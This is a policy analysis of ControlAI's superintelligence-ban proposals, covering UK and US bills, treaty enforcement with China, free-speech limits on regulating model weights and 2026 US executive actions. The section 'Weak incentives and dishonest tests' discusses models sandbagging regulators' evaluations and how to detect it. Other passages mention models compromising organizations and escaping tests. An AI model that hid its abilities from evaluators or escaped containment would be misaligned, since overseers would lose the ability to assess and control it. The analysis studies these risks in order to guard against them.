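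The government said the bill was not the right approach. It was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament set the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would get little further without government support. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

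A much smaller measure also failed. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would allow the authorities to halt a runaway AI system before it damaged critical infrastructure. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, even as a last resort in an emergency, so it is a long way from licensing training runs.

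ControlAI also asked Parliament for much less than it had asked for in 2024. Its draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would not require licences for training, compute or applications. It also would not ban AI that lacks a safety case, so ordinary chatbots would stay legal. Instead of needing a licence, as in the 2024 plan, the largest suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power they use and, if known, what they use it for, and show the government these records on request.

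The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security by neutralizing, displacing or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Regulators wouldn't have to measure general intelligence to apply this definition, but they can't safely test whether a model could defeat an army. An excellent hacking tool that gets around the intelligence services might also qualify, even if it is useless at everything else.

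ControlAI dealt better with AIs that improve AIs. The draft would forbid automated AI research only where the system acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage. A programmer could let an assistant write her training code, and an AI could propose an experiment if somebody approved it first. This rule is far more workable than a ban on playing "a major role".

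Other parts of the draft are harsh. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human control. Work designed to materially improve any of them counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Companies would face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater. A beneficial purpose is no defence. Read literally, the draft covers a security company that trains an AI to break into its clients' networks to find weak points, so it needs an exemption for defensive work.

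After a conviction, the court would order the model's weights forfeited, along with every copy and derivative, and would normally order them destroyed. This would work for weights on a company's servers but would do little about published weights, because the draft applies only to activity in the United Kingdom and inspectors could not enter private homes.

### Could China keep to it?

Apart Research, which organizes short research competitions on AI safety, held one with ControlAI in June 2025 to look for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, two of the plan's writers, gave feedback on an entry about China. Its author assumed that China had signed the treaty and asked what could then go wrong.

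The plan's regulators are supposed to be independent of politics. The author doubts that China can have such a regulator, because the central government, local governments and powerful companies can all put pressure on it. The regulator might under-report one training run, then accept a test on which a model had deliberately done badly, and eventually cover for a laboratory that was developing superintelligence. Two precedents are China's attempt in the early 2000s to regulate electricity independently and the authorities' decision in 2020 to halt the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company. Chinese agencies also enforce their existing AI rules unevenly, in campaigns that follow the wishes of the leadership.

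One proposed repair is to drop the demand for independence and ask for competence, transparency and outside checks. China already runs its civil nuclear industry this way. Its nuclear authorities belong to Party-led ministries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites alongside them.

This is sensible, and the Ant case gives some reason for optimism. Chinese regulators halted the share listing of Ant, one of the country's most valuable companies, days before trading was due to begin. If the leadership came to believe that superintelligence threatened its own rule, it could stop a laboratory just as quickly. The risk is that it could also tell the regulator to ignore violations.

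Chinese local officials also have a reason to protect a successful AI company from inspectors, because Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected heavy industry by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. The cheating declined once the central government sent its own inspection teams. The paper argues that similar conditions exist in Anhui, which backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and in Guizhou, which has built an economy around data centres.

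Governments can't openly accuse one country's local officials of dishonesty in a treaty, so the author would have the international inspectorate offer those officials equipment and training, which would also let inspectors watch their work. China could also bring enforcement under central control, but the author is unsure about this because it would mean even less independence.

Laboratories might evade the rules without help from officials, for example by training parts of a model below the threshold and then merging them. The author expects weak oversight inside Chinese companies to make this easier. The precedent is Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. The proposed remedies include building security into chips and saving copies of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors can check the developer's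 account of the training. Party committees already inside companies and research institutes could enforce these rules.

But inspectors should be as suspicious of American AI companies as of Chinese ones, because internal oversight can be weak in both countries. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had compromised three organizations after a misunderstanding with the firm that ran its tests, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

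The last problem is that China's government might leave the treaty. China cannot yet make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it has a good reason to stay in a treaty that protects its access to foreign ones. That reason disappears once it can make its own. This argument is based on incentives and the general habit of states to drop treaties that no longer suit them, without a specifically Chinese precedent.

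The incentive is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a government values a secret AI programme at $100 billion and expects a 50% chance of getting caught. Sanctions will deter it only if they would cost more than

$100 billion ÷ 0.5 = $200 billion.

A chip embargo might do serious harm to a country that imports its chips, but almost none to one that makes them. A government would see no value in an AI programme if it expected to lose control of what it built. ControlAI's treaty therefore depends even more on persuading governments of the danger than on catching cheats.

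*A Narrow Path* deals with defection in Phase 1, after states have set up the treaty. The author wants inducements from the beginning. Members would get access to markets, to advanced chips with built-in monitoring, and to the best safety-tested models. Their scientists would get senior positions at GUARD, the plan's joint laboratory. Members would also agree early on how to share the profits of any safe and very capable AI. States that stayed out or cheated would face sanctions.

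The offer of chips conflicts with American policy. In November 2026, members of Congress were pressing for stricter controls on chip exports to China in the annual defence bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks such controls would strengthen America's bargaining position if it ever negotiates an AI treaty. They might do so for a few years, but every restriction also gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, which would make it easier for China to walk away from negotiations.

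The same argument applies to the United States, whose companies design the leading AI chips. The author recognizes this and suggests that the US government and the leading American companies may now be a bigger obstacle than the Chinese government.

### Weak incentives and dishonest tests

The second entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T and archived in Longterm Wiki, recommended a moratorium on general AI. It also found that the plan gives states too few incentives to sign, that its licensing framework is unfair, and that it makes no provision for rare and extreme events. Giftson would start oversight at the factories that make the chips. He concedes that his proposed changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

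The sprint's reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out its points about sandbagging and the lack of incentives to join the treaty in Phase 0. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A developer might train a model to sandbag a regulator's test, or a capable model might do so without instructions if it could tell it was being tested and had a reason to hide its ability.

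Sandbagging would damage the remote-worker test in particular, since a model could avoid regulation by deliberately doing badly on it. The compute thresholds are less vulnerable because a model can't change how much computation went into its training, which is a good reason to keep them despite their other weaknesses. A regulator could also fine-tune a model on the test tasks and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest the model already had the ability. To do this, the regulator would need access to the weights and a right to demand them.

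Both entries found that the treaty gives states too little reason to join. ControlAI could fix much of this in the plan's text by promising benefits in Phase 0. Making the promise credible would be harder, because GUARD would not exist yet and the countries with the best models would have to give something away first.

### The votes in Congress

Two American lawmakers have gone further than Sobel. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September 2026. Under the House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ControlAI's threshold for a training licence, and would adjust that figure every year. Until the department had staff and safety rules,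 nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public.

This proposal resembles *A Narrow Path* more than any other from a legislator in 2026, although *A Narrow Path* has no general pause. It would also affect people who use open-weight models. A hospital could keep running Llama 3.1 405B but not adapt it to its own records. It could still adapt DeepSeek-V3, which is below the threshold. A president who disliked the new department and refused to staff it would only prolong the pause.

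The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or can act to destroy or disempower humanity. Reckless violations of some provisions could lead to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The definition is open to this objection because it doesn't specify which humans the AI must surpass. A chatbot may know more than the average adult about most academic subjects and still know less than a specialist in each. Because violators could face long prison sentences, Congress would have to choose between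 these standards.

ControlAI has drafted its own legislation for Congress. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that the draft would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including for defence. He also rejects the "pacing" that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for, arguing that slowing down on the way to superintelligence does not remove the danger.

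The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for AI legislation. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A bill supported by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin thinks that is achievable, since several Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI and almost 80% of Republican voters want safety rules even if they slow development.

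But President Trump opposes binding AI rules. To override his veto, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Wiblin expects those votes to be very hard to get for any strong bill. He sees better chances for whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress, a requirement that companies secure their weights against theft before training more powerful models, and perhaps kill switches.

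That last measure deserves more attention from ControlAI. It would make permission to train depend on a safety condition, which is the central idea of the plan's training licence. It also appeals to people who worry about China but have never thought about extinction, and it might lead people to ask why a developer should protect a model's weights from spies and then publish them.

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence, but Mayor Kerry Thomson announced a veto in November. According to IPM's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had, and she was troubled that it might have to monitor private digital activity. The ordinance's author conceded that nobody could enforce it for now. Inspecting data centres for superintelligence isn't a city's job, but a national government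 would have to answer the same questions, and the question about private activity gets harder to answer as capable models run on smaller machines.

### Free speech and model weights

An American law would also have to survive in court. Requiring a licence to release model weights looks a lot like prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they publish. Courts are especially hostile to such rules because the First Amendment protects speech.

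The best precedent for publishers is *Bernstein*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program, and the government required him to get a licence before publishing it online. In 1999, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas. It expressed no opinion on the machine-readable version that a computer runs.

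Model weights are closer to the machine-readable version, because a list of 405 billion numbers communicates very little to a person. A publisher could reply that researchers study weights, and that a model's answers reflect its developer's choices about what it should say.

Even if weights count as speech, the government might win. In *Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The law targeted what the program did, so the court applied a more lenient test, which requires that a rule serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule that covered only weights that help people build biological weapons could pass.

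ControlAI's plan would be hard to support with evidence. Even under the more lenient test, the Supreme Court has required the government to show that the harm is real, not merely conjectural. Laboratory trials could show that a particular model gives amateurs dangerous skills, but it is much harder to prove that a future model might cause human extinction.

The training licence applies before there is anything to publish, but if a regulator refused one only because the developer intended to release the weights, the developer could still argue that the refusal amounted to a publishing ban. Lawmakers would do better to base the refusal on the lack of a shutdown procedure, since that rule would apply equally to a company that kept its weights private but could not switch the model off.

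### What Washington did in 2026

The Trump administration took one step that looks a little like licensing when it issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 on voluntary reviews of models before release. *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the White House had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but delayed it while officials argued over how to balance federal oversight against innovation. The firm expects the order to affect cybersecurity reviews and government requests for access to models.

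*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* calls this arrangement licensing in its title, and the term partly fits. A company that sells to the government, or fears an investigation, may feel unable to refuse a review or ignore the reviewers' recommendations. In that case, it would effectively need approval.

But the order rules out mandatory licensing before release, as The Standard notes, and a developer can legally decline the review. Calling the review a licence makes it sound much closer to ControlAI's plan than it is. Nobody can know how voluntary the system is until a company releases a model against the reviewers' advice and it becomes clear whether the company will be punished.

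The review is still usefully timed, because it falls between a model's training and its release. If Congress made the review compulsory and let the government refuse permission to release a model, that would create the release licence that ControlAI's plan lacks.

The administration's response to the companies in September is much stronger evidence against the plan's adoption. The heads of leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, and Trump refused to slow American AI down. A slower pace would have meant giving up far less than a 20-year ban would, and much of the industry was asking for it. His administration is not completely united on this. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance as telling AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", though Vance left the companies to decide whether they were.

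Trump will leave office in January 2029, and his successor may disagree with him. The same is true of any president who adopts the plan. Twenty years includes five presidential elections, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office. Suppose that each new presidential term brings a 20% chance of a government that abandons the plan. The chance that it survives five of them is

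0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

An act of Congress would last longer than an executive order, because repealing it takes votes in both houses. A treaty might last longer still, if leaving it meant losing access to chips or to GUARD's models. This is another reason to include these incentives in Phase 0.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. This was a small step, but the most encouraging one for ControlAI. Phase 1 of the plan requires the two governments to exchange information that both would rather keep secret, and they could practise by reporting accidents. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, officials in Beijing would know whom to contact. But reporting accidents would not stop either country from training whatever models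 it likes.
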